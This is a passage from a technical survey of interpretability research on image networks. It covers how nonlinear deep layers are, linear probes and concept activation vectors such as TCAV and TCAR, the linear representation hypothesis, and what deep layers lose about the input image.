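Entropy and affinity can differ on how nonlinear a ReLU is. In the earlier table, the ReLUs that are on for 90% and 10% of inputs have affinity scores of 0.96 and 0.27, but each has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The two measures differ more for units that never switch on, which have zero entropy but are the limiting case of extreme nonlinearity for the affinity score. Such units can be common in deep layers. *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks* (Chen, Gamst and Walker, 2016) describes a fully connected network with 20 hidden layers, trained for five steps, in which 5% of the units in the third layer, 20% in the tenth and 30% in the twentieth output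 zero for all the data. Entropy is the better guide here to whether depth adds kinks to h, because a unit that is always off adds none.

Two findings about residual networks also seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Janik and Witaszczyk found that the ReLUs that follow each addition are off about half the time in the last block, while Bouniot and colleagues found the same ReLUs to be almost linear. This is possible because entropy measures how often a ReLU switches, not how much it cuts off. For example, if the shortcut carries a 0 and the block adds −0.01, the ReLU is off but changes the value by only 0.01.

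### How many nonlinear layers a network needs

Another way to find out how much the ReLUs do is to remove them. Ben Dror, Raviv and colleagues (2021), in *Layer Folding*, replaced every ReLU in a trained network with

αx + (1 − α) · ReLU(x),

using one trainable α for each layer. At α = 0 this is the original ReLU, and at α = 1 it is a straight line. They then continued training with a penalty of 1 − α² for each layer, which pushes α towards 1 unless the loss of accuracy pushes back. Almost every α ended up close to 0 or 1. Where it exceeded 0.9, they removed the ReLU and merged the two convolutions on either side of it. Two 3×3 filters in a row, for example, become a single 5×5 filter.

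On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only slightly until about 8 nonlinear layers remained, and then dropped sharply. On CIFAR-100 the drop came at about 10. The table gives networks folded to roughly that point:

| Original network | Layers left, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Layers left, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 9 | 89.8% | 11 | 67.9% |
| ResNet-32 | 9 | 90.0% | 11 | 68.2% |
| ResNet-44 | 9 | 89.9% | 11 | 68.0% |
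| ResNet-56 | 10 | 90.3% | 10 | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 9 | 93.9% | 12 | 72.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 93.2% | 12 | 73.2% |

ResNet-56 lost more than four fifths of its layers and ended up about as deep as the folded ResNet-20, so the number of nonlinear layers a network needs seems to depend mostly on the task. The ReLUs the method removed were not concentrated in early or late layers, so these results don't suggest that deep ReLUs are more or less essential than the rest.

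Folding retrains the network, so the remaining layers can take over computation from the removed ones. The result therefore shows that a network with ten nonlinear layers can perform the task, but not that the other 46 layers of the original ResNet-56 behaved linearly.

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, removed ReLUs one channel at a time, so a layer could become partly linear. ResNet-56's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.9% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100. They then counted the remaining nonlinear units that a signal crosses on an average path from input to output. For a given task and penalty, this number was nearly constant regardless of the original network's depth, and it was higher for harder tasks.

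They also trained the partly linear networks from scratch. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 reached 66.8% this way, 1.5 points less than when they trained it with all its ReLUs and removed some afterwards. Without residual connections, the gap was larger, 45.3% against 54.8%. Some of a network's ReLUs therefore seem to help it learn harder tasks, even though the trained classifier can work without them.

*dynActivation* (2026) trained the shape of every activation function along with the weights. In a 50-layer network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the early layers ended up with curved functions and the middle and deep layers with nearly straight ones, so the steps did become more linear with depth. But MNIST is an easy task. Ben Dror and colleagues' fully connected networks kept their accuracy on it with only two nonlinear layers. Most of the 50 layers were barely needed, so the pattern may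 not carry over to photographs.

### The map from the image to each layer

For a ReLU network, h can be computed exactly around a given image, although nothing so far measures h itself. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* explains how to do this by setting the weight-matrix rows for units that are off to zero, then multiplying the matrices of all the layers up to the chosen one. The product gives the pixel weights for each unit, which are valid throughout the image's linear region.

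The paper applies this to a network with three hidden layers trained on photographs of faces. A unit in the first layer has the same pixel weights whenever it is on, but one unit in the third layer had at least four different sets of pixel weights, depending on the image. This is direct evidence that h becomes more nonlinear with depth in a trained network. However, the network is small and fully connected, and the paper illustrates the differences without measuring their size.

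No study seems to have followed h through the layers of trained convolutional networks like this, or to have fitted the best affine map from the pixels to the activations at successive depths and reported how the R² changes.

The closest measurement covers the whole network, from the image to the class scores. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, trained an 8-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the VGG on CIFAR-100 as well. They shifted each of 1,024 training images by a few pixels in eight directions, so that the shifted copies form a circle, and joined neighbouring copies with straight lines. Along these paths they counted the linear regions. They also measured how far each class score f strays from the straight line a that joins its values at the two ends of a segment:

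absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

The two measures were at most weakly correlated across paths, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27. When the team replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function, the deviation increased on almost every path, while the number of regions rose in the ResNet but fell in the VGG.

The team then trained ResNets of different widths on data with 20% wrong labels. The number of regions kept growing with width. The deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit every training label. In wider networks, both the deviation and the error on new images fell. The widest networks must therefore compute similar functions in neighbouring regions, so counting regions overstates how quickly the pixel weights at one image stop being useful for nearby images.

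Training makes the full map more nonlinear by both measures. In every setting, the deviation was higher after training than before on at least 99% of paths, and the number of regions was higher on at least 79%. The result for regions is more convincing because absolute deviation is not adjusted for scale. Doubling all the class scores would double the deviation without changing the regions, and class scores usually grow during training. Path length has the same weakness, and Hu and colleagues report that batch normalization shortens it.

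Two other lines of research seem relevant to h but provide limited evidence about it. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel, Hartmann and Wand, in *Ringing ReLUs*, gradually changed a network's weights and decomposed the resulting changes in its output into slow and fast oscillations. In a random network, changes to an early layer's weights produced more fast oscillations than changes to a late layer's, because they passed through more ReLUs. Residual connections dampened the effect. These results are evidence more about g, the map from a layer to the output, than about h. When Ali Mehmeti-Göpel (2024), in *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement during training, the fast oscillations had largely disappeared after a few steps. He cautions that the scale of the oscillations may have changed, making them harder to detect.

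*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats each layer's representation as a point and measures the distances between the points. In trained networks, the path from the image to the target was far from the shortest one, and it turned more sharply from layer to layer than before training. This is only weak evidence of nonlinearity, because an affine map can also change a representation a lot, for example by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

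The folding experiments give a stronger argument. The class scores are a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before them. If h were close to affine at that layer over the whole range of images, the network would be close to a linear classifier of pixels, and folding could remove nearly every ReLU with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, folding can't go much below eight nonlinear layers without hurting accuracy. The remaining ReLUs don't cluster at either end of the network, so h probably becomes more nonlinear gradually with depth.

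Nonlinearity probably accumulates more slowly than the number of layers suggests, especially in residual networks. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) builds on Veit and colleagues' 2016 idea that a residual network acts like a collection of paths of different lengths, because a signal can either pass through each block or take the shortcut around it. ResNet-56 has 27 blocks, so if we count every combination equally, the average path passes through 13.5 of them. Even a path made only of shortcuts still meets the ReLU after each addition, but those ReLUs have affinity scores near 1.

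How fast h departs from a weighted sum of the pixels is still unknown, but it would not be hard to measure for small images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 photographs, which is enough to fit an affine map to every unit in the network and test it on new images.

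## Linear readouts of deep layers and the concept explanations built on them

Pixel weights describe a deep layer less accurately as h becomes more nonlinear. But many explanations of deep layers use only the activations and what a linear classifier can extract from them, and a nonlinear h often makes that extraction easier.

Two groups of images are linearly separable in a layer if some weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, w·h(x) + b, is positive for every image in one group and negative for every image in the other. Geometrically, a hyperplane in activation space separates the two groups.

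### How a ReLU makes a class readable

The smallest example is XOR (exclusive or). An image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each dark (0) or bright (1), and belongs to the class if exactly one is bright. No weighted sum of the pixels can separate this class from the rest. For any weights, the scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same total as the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1), but separation would require one total to be positive and the other negative.

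Now let a layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| x₁, x₂ | In the class? | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The readout h₁ − 2h₂ gives the class exactly. The ReLU in h₁ has no effect because its input is never negative, so only h₂ is nonlinear. On these four images, h₂ is still fairly close to linear: its best affine fit, (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, has an R² of 2/3. In the readout, the linear part of −2h₂ cancels h₁ and leaves a constant plus the nonlinear remainder, which identifies the class. A layer can therefore be mostly linear in the pixels and still separate a class only because of its nonlinear part.

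Separability also depends on how many activations a layer has. If it has 399 or more, a linear readout can almost always split 400 images into any two groups, even random ones. A readout is therefore evidence about a layer only if it also works on images it was not fitted to.

### Probes at every depth

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared the layers of a trained network by fitting a separate linear readout, or probe, to each one. Each probe predicts the image's class from that layer's output, and the network itself doesn't change. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution, and a high error reflects the layer rather than an unlucky training run.

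They applied this to ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, and averaged each channel over the image to keep the probes small. The errors are for new ImageNet photographs:

| Position in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
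| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The larger number of channels available to deeper probes can't be the main reason for the improvement. The error barely changed between blocks 7 and 8, where the number of channels doubled, and then fell by 26 points over five blocks with the same number of channels. Averaging is a more serious caveat because it discards where in the image each feature occurred, which probably hurts the early layers most.

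In Inception v3, each probe used 1,000 randomly chosen activations, and the error again fell almost steadily with depth. This comparison is also imperfect, because 1,000 activations make up a quarter of some layers and less than 1% of others.

Classes become more separable in deeper layers because the layers convert information already present in the pixels into a more usable form, not because they add information about the class. Alain and Bengio compare the pixels to a picture of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains the lion but doesn't let a person recognize it in time to escape. Training requires the usable form only at the last layer, so the gradual improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

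Some of the linear separability between classes arises without training. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the layers cut the error of linear probes from 8% to 2% while their weights were still random, and the first ReLU produced the largest drop.

An earlier experiment examined straight lines between representations rather than flat boundaries separating them. Averaging the pixels of two face photographs produces a double exposure with two overlapping mouths. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) instead averaged the representations of two faces and converted the result back into an image. When they averaged representations from the second layer of their networks, the resulting image had one mouth and looked like a plausible face. They suggest that natural images lie near a curved surface in pixel space and that deeper layers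 flatten it, so that a straight line between the representations of two images stays on the surface. When they combined an image with its nearest neighbour, the choice of layer made no visible difference.

These networks were deep belief networks and auto-encoders with two hidden layers, not convolutional classifiers, and they can turn activations back into images. Some of the improvement may also come from this conversion, since a model that has learned to output faces will tend to output a face. The result is now mostly of historical interest because later studies measure directions in modern image networks without this conversion.

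### Concept activation vectors

Probes can also test for things other than the classes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a way to test a network for any concept that a user can illustrate with examples, even if nobody considered it when training the network. For example, an auditor who suspects a husky classifier of relying on snow would collect images with snow and random images, run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and fit a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector (CAV), v, which points toward activations more typical of snow.

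The accompanying test, TCAV, measures whether a step in that direction raises a class score. For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

where gₖ is the part of the output map that computes the score of class k, and ∇gₖ is its gradient with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Users also repeat the procedure with vectors fitted to random images, and disregard a concept whose scores are no different from those.

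A TCAV score of 0.9 for snow and huskies means that a small step towards snow would raise the husky score for 90% of husky images. The TCAV score does not measure how much the husky score would rise, so it can be 1 even when the effect is negligible.

TCAV relies on two assumptions about linearity. First, it assumes that a linear boundary separates images with the concept from images without it, so that one direction can represent the concept. Second, because a derivative describes only a tiny step, S(x) predicts the effect of actually adding snow only if g is close to linear over that distance. Suppose the amount of snow is a and the class score is ReLU(a − 1). At a = 0.5 the sensitivity is 0, but raising a to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

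Going deeper leaves fewer nonlinear steps in g, which makes the assumption about g safer. Nothing similar protects the assumption about the concept.

### Concepts that a flat cut cannot separate

A network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras has to make the four classes linearly separable in its last layer, because the class scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations. It doesn't have to make striped animals linearly separable from unstriped ones, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) show with this example in *Concept Activation Regions*. If the classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one class from the other three. But no straight line can separate the two striped classes from the two unstriped ones, because each pair occupies opposite corners, as in the XOR problem.

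Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear classifier with one that can have curved boundaries. The result is a concept activation region, which can consist of several separate clusters. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

They compared the two approaches on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, another for heartbeats, and an Inception v3 for 200 species of birds. For each concept, such as loops in the digits or wing colours in the birds, they fitted both kinds of classifier to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested them on new examples. The curved boundaries were more accurate, with the largest advantage in the deepest layers, and their accuracy tended to rise with depth. The deep layers therefore distinguish the concepts, but a flat boundary captures less of the distinction than a curved one.

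Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the growing gap to the shrinking number of activations, since a separating hyperplane is easier to find when a layer has many more activations than there are examples. This is probably only part of the reason, because separating the training examples does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

TCAR scores also matched human annotations better than TCAV scores did. Their correlation with the true share of images that show a concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings, for example. But the comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures which concepts occur in a class, whereas TCAV is meant to measure which concepts affect the class's score. TCAR's formula does not involve g. A concept can appear in every image of a class without affecting the network's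 decision, so TCAR can't replace TCAV for an auditor who wants to know whether snow affects that decision.

### The same concept in different layers

Even where flat cuts work well in every layer, the vectors from different layers need not have the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer always amounts to adding v₂ in the later one:

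f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for all activations a.

If f is affine with weights M, adding v₁ to its input always changes its output by v₂ = Mv₁. This does not hold for even a single ReLU. With v₁ = 1, an activation of 2 rises to 3 and the ReLU's output rises by 1, but an activation of −2 rises to −1 and the output stays at 0, so no single v₂ describes both cases.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a smooth f, consistent vectors exist only if f is a linear map plus, at most, a function that repeats with every step of v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have that form. When the researchers optimized directly for a consistent pair of vectors for stripes in ResNet-50, some error always remained. The ordinary concept vectors were still more consistent than random ones.

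The conclusion of a test can depend on the layer tested. In ResNet-50, a linear classifier recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. Near the end of the network, TCAV indicated that stripes raise the scores for tigers and leopards, but in earlier layers it indicated no effect. In a smaller network trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

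Such contradictions are the exception. Across 6 classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50, the layers were evenly split on the direction of the effect in 2.1% of cases, and in 14% at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite direction to the rest. The figures for the synthetic images were 5.5% and 23%. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, two conflicting results can both be right, but a claim such as "the network is sensitive to stripes" is incomplete without the layer it refers to.

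A concept vector can also represent something other than its label. In one version of the synthetic dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. The vector for "red" partly pointed towards "triangle", and according to TCAV, red raised the score for striped triangles. But the network recognised all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on colour. A vector's meaning also depends on the images chosen as examples without the concept. For a network that diagnoses skin cancer, classifiers trained to separate images with a medical feature from random images were only 50–65% accurate, so Nicolson and colleagues also used images in which experts had marked the feature as absent.

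### Agreement close to the output

After the final averaging step in networks such as ResNet-50, the assumption about g holds exactly. The score of class k is wₖ·a + bₖ, where a is the averaged activations, so the gradient is wₖ for every image. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-TCAV* that the sensitivity wₖ·v is therefore the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In the XOR network, where g is h₁ − 2h₂, a step along h₂ lowers the output by twice the step's length for all four images, which gives a TCAV score of 0.

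(This applies to class scores. The softmax probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes, so its sensitivity can vary from image to image.)

A score of 1 here means only that wₖ and v point in broadly the same direction. The score takes little compute because it needs no images of the class, so Aslam and colleagues tested whether it could replace the scores of earlier layers. They define agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the TCAV scores of two layers. The table compares the last five blocks of ResNet-50 with the averaged layer that follows them. In all but the last column, v is essentially the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean of those without it. In the last column, v comes from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for TCAV.

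| Block | Faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

If the averaged layer's TCAV scores are all 0 or 1, a block whose scores are all an uninformative 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5. The 0.24 in the bottom row therefore means that block 12's scores were mostly opposite to the averaged layer's. The ImageNet test covered only one concept, stripes, in a few animal classes, but ImageNet is the most varied dataset in the study. Aslam and colleagues propose the averaged layer as a substitute for any of the last five layers. On ImageNet, the table supports this for the last three blocks at most, and only with an SVM.

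Other networks were less regular. In DenseNet-121, tested on faces, agreement was 0.20 for the layer just before the averaging step and 1.00 for the layer before that. The method of fitting v can matter as much as the choice of layer. When the same network was recognising blond hair, the TCAV score of "necktie" for people without blond hair was always 1 with the difference of means, but with an SVM it averaged 0.45 and varied widely between fits. An SVM depends heavily on the few examples closest to its decision boundary, so a new random set of comparison images can change the vector's direction.

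A concept explanation can be poor even when g is exactly linear. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja examined methods that automatically find concept vectors in the final layer and give each one an importance for each class. The network's class scores are weighted sums, so a weighted sum of the concepts should be able to reproduce them. They computed that sum, compared it with the network's scores for all classes, and found that many methods with convincing pictures were not faithful to the network.

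Some earlier evaluations missed this because they trained an extra network to turn the concepts back into class scores. In one such evaluation, random concepts reached a top-class accuracy of 97.6%, while a perfect explanation reached only 9.0%. The extra network had evidently learned to do the classification itself.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Concept vectors are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has quickly become popular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025. Most of the evidence it reviews comes from language models, so it may not apply to convolutional networks.

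The strong form of the hypothesis is that all features are linear. There are counterexamples in language models, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form is that some features are linear, which no counterexample can disprove. The survey proposes that every claim should instead name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and specify whether it is about formation or use. Formation means that a linear readout can recover the feature, and use means that changing the feature in that layer changes the output accordingly. Probes are evidence of formation only. TCAV is meant to address use, but it computes a derivative at each image instead of changing the feature.

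### Readable features that the network ignores

A feature can be perfectly readable in one layer and have no effect on the output, because a later layer can give it a weight of zero. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* with a convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothes. They coloured the pictures and varied how closely the colour correlated with the type of clothing. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was random and therefore useless for the task.

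The Linear Centroids Hypothesis states that features are directions among a network's centroids instead of among its activations. For a chosen stretch of the network, the centroid at an image is Jᵀ1, the sum of the rows of the matrix J of that stretch's slopes at the image. In a ReLU network, for example, the slopes depend only on which ReLUs are on. If colour never switches a ReLU, the centroids are the same for every colour, and no probe can recover colour from them. In the experiment with clothes, a probe could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task.

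This solves one problem but creates another, because a probe on centroids can find only features that change which affine function applies. If the stretch of network is affine, its slopes are the same for all images, so the centroids contain no features, not even those that determine the output. For the last step of a classifier, where the class scores are weighted sums, the probe would find nothing.

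The evidence for convolutional networks is also still limited. Besides the clothes experiment, Walker and colleagues show that images with two different textures form distinct directions among the centroids of a ResNet-50. Their tests of automatic feature discovery use vision transformers, and their tests on individual neurons and on true and false statements use language models.

They also argue that linear separability is at least necessary for a network to treat two groups of images as distinct features. Their proof assumes that some single ReLU switches on for one group and not for the other. But a network could use stripes without having such a unit, if it used stripes on big cats to recognise tigers and stripes on hoofed animals to recognise zebras. A linear probe for stripes in general could then fail. So neither the success nor the failure of a linear probe shows whether a network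 uses a concept.

### One concept, several directions

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether image networks have one direction per concept. They examined the final representations of 46 networks, some convolutional and some transformers. For a change such as "two to three", they used images from different settings, including handwritten digits, raised fingers and rendered spheres. They paired each image of a two with a similar image of a three from the same setting and calculated the difference between the two representations. If the concept has one direction, these differences should be roughly parallel.

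Within a single setting, they were more parallel than chance in 99.1% of tests. When the direction came from one setting and the differences from another, the figure was 52.2%, and it varied greatly between concepts:

| Change | Tests across settings that beat chance |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
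| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Directions transfer well when a concept's visual cues stay the same, as the shape of a horse does in a photograph and a sketch, but poorly when the concept looks completely different, as wetness does on a street and on a dog.

Even within a setting, directions that are more parallel than chance can be far from parallel. In a transformer trained to predict class labels, the differences between twos and threes were typically about 60 degrees away from their average direction. In that network, 8 of the 12 combinations of different settings were no more parallel than chance, while all 12 were more parallel than chance in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Networks with more consistent directions within settings generally also had more consistent directions across them.

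For concept vectors, this condition is more demanding than separability. A flat cut can separate clean rooms from dirty ones even if the changes from clean to dirty point in many directions, but we can then learn little from the cut about what happens to a particular image when someone adds dirt. A vector for stripes learned from pictures of fabric may also not be the one the network uses for animals, so it is safer to take the examples of a concept from the same kind of images as the class under study.

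Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for examples. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each representation as a sum of a few of them, which again assumes that features are linear. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tested whether the resulting directions are interpretable. A language model described what activates each direction, then used only that description to predict where the direction would activate in other images. Prediction accuracy did not correlate with the standard quality measures, such as how few directions a representation needs. A representation can therefore have the expected linear structure even if people cannot easily interpret its directions. All the image networks in this study were vision transformers.

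### Whether readability keeps rising with depth

In ResNet-50, probes for the class improve up to the last block. In language models, probes for other properties, such as sentiment and political perspective, tend to work best in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, readouts of properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy were most effective at layer 15. The survey lists this pattern as unexplained. Existing proofs don't explain it because they assume that the output is a softmax of weighted sums of the representation, which is true only of the last layer.

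The difference may come from the feature rather than the type of network. Training forces the last layer of an image classifier to make the classes linearly separable. A language model's last layer has to do the same for the next word, but not for sentiment. If this is right, linear readouts of stripes or snow in a convolutional network should be most accurate before the last layer, even though readouts of the class keep improving. In the deep layers that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested, linear boundaries fell increasingly behind curved ones. This fits the prediction but supports it only indirectly, because they measured how linear boundaries did relative to curved ones.

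How the feature is defined also matters. In one experiment covered by the survey, researchers probed a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves. When they asked whether a piece was black or white, the probes were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer when they instead asked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

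## What deep layers lose about the image

A linear readout can identify an image's class from a deep layer even if the layer has lost most of the image's other details. This loss matters more for explanations that reconstruct the image from a layer's activations to show what the layer contains.

Whether an operation is linear doesn't determine whether it loses information. Averaging two pixels is linear but loses information, since (2, 8) and (4, 6) both average to 5. Cubing a pixel is nonlinear, but taking the cube root recovers the original value. ReLU is nonlinear and also loses information, since it maps both −1 and −7 to 0.

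h can become less nonlinear with depth, because a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's kinks, as when ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x. But a later layer can't restore information that an earlier layer has lost. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that if two images have identical activations at one layer, they have identical activations at every later layer.

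### Searching for a matching image

Inversion is a way to find out what a layer has kept. Researchers record the layer's activations for an image x₀ and then search for an image x that produces the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce

C · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖² / ‖h(x₀)‖² + R(x).

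The fraction measures how far the activations are from the target. R(x) penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours natural-looking images. C sets the balance between the fraction and R(x).

Suppose a layer only averages two pixels, the target is 5, and there is no R(x). A search that starts at (1, 3) raises both pixels by 3 and ends at (4, 6), while one that starts at (9, 5) lowers both by 2 and ends at (7, 3). Both results match the target. The layer keeps no information about the difference between the two pixels, so that difference comes entirely from the starting point. Comparing the results of searches from several starting points can therefore reveal what a layer has lost.

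Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the layers of AlexNet and two VGG networks. With a large enough C, they could match AlexNet's activations to within 10–20% even in the deepest layers. For a photograph of a fox, inverting the first few layers produced a nearly exact copy. Inversions of the remaining convolutional layers kept details of that particular fox, but less and less sharply. Inverting the final, fully connected layers produced a jumble of fox parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph.

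They also ran four searches for each of several deep layers of VGG-16. The searches from a late convolutional layer returned a wading bird with its legs in different positions, and an abstract painting with the same overall texture but with its edges and colours in different places. The searches from a fully connected layer showed the bird several times in one picture, at different positions and sizes.

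### Many images with nearly the same activations

In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) tested whether searches on ResNet-50 give different results because some get stuck before reaching the target. He added faint noise to a photograph and measured how much the activations changed. Images found by inverting an untrained network matched the target activations more closely than the noisy photograph did, even when they looked nothing like the original. As the search continued, the activations moved closer to the target while the image moved further from the photograph. This showed that the search was working and that many different images give nearly the same activations. Badger found signs of the same effect in the deepest block of a trained ResNet-50. When he inverted the trained network's activations for a Dalmatian, the images from the first three stages had the dog's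 own spots, but those from the last two had different ones.

Badger attributes this loss to pooling, filters that move in large steps, and ReLU. A shortage of activations doesn't explain it, since the fourth stage of ResNet-50 has over 369,000 of them and the image has only 268,203 numbers. Badger argues that if ReLU sets half the units to zero, each layer needs twice as many units as the last to preserve the image. That seems too strict, because an image of n numbers can vary in only n independent ways, and the first layer's output can't vary in more than that, however wide the layer is.

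Badger also showed that information about the image can be lost without any nonlinearity, using fully connected networks with no activation functions and an input of 2,523 numbers. When the first hidden layer had 1,000 or 2,000 units, longer searches matched the output more closely, but the resulting image never approached the original. The image did approach the original when the layer had more than 2,523 units.

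A linear network can lose much of the information about an image in practice even if it is invertible in principle. Badger built an exactly invertible one with three layers of 2,523 units. Tiny changes to its output usually corresponded to changes in the image more than a million times larger than faint noise. Each layer shrinks some directions much more than others, so after several layers some differences between images are too small to recover reliably.

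It is less clear whether training adds to the loss. In Badger's experiments, training sharpened reconstructions from early layers but not from late ones. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, however, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) recovered photographic detail from all 16 convolutional layers of an untrained VGG-19, but barely recovered outlines from the last pooling layer of a trained one. They selected random weights that gave good reconstructions, although unselected random weights also gave better reconstructions than the trained network. Their VGG used average pooling, which may preserve more than the maximum pooling and larger strides in ResNet-50. How much an untrained network loses therefore seems to depend on its architecture, and training can remove detail or make it harder to recover.

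Images that share a deep representation can be harder to recognize than the rearranged fox. Feather and colleagues generated images to match the originals' activations in ten vision networks, without penalizing unnatural images. The correlation between activations was usually close to 1, but many images generated from late layers look like noise. People choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance on these images, while the network used to generate them recognized them as easily as the originals. Adding a smoothness penalty made the images easier for people to recognize, so R(x) probably helped make the fox recognizable in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions.

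Other networks usually failed to recognize such images too, so much of what a network's deep layer ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that images that match the late layers of several convolutional networks at once can look natural and recognizable.

Early and middle layers can preserve an image even when their activations are very noisy. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the activations of a trained VGG-19 until their correlation with the original activations was only 0.3. Inverting the noisy activations of the lower layers still produced images with a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original. The deepest layers tolerated less noise.

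### How much of its own input a layer preserves

An October 2026 study puts numbers on the loss at each layer. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, examined nine trained ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet18, ResNet50, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. For each convolutional layer, they took the patch of input that the filters cover at one position, x, and the layer's outputs at that position. They then fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the outputs. The layer's recoverability is the share of the patch's variance that the reconstruction x̂ captures on new images:

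R² = 1 − MSE(x, x̂) / Var(x)

where MSE is the mean squared error. Simple cases show what this measures:

| Step | Loses information? | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| Average two unrelated pixels | Yes | 0.50 |
| Average two pixels with a correlation of 0.9 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Cube a pixel spread evenly between −1 and 1 | No | 0.84 |

Averaging loses little information when the pixels are nearly equal. Cubing scores below 1 only because a linear decoder can't take cube roots. Spiridonov and colleagues also tried nonlinear decoders, which recovered more from layers that compress their input, so the linear results are lower bounds on how much information a layer keeps about the image.

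Across the layers with filters wider than one pixel, recoverability started close to 1 in seven of the nine networks and dropped to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

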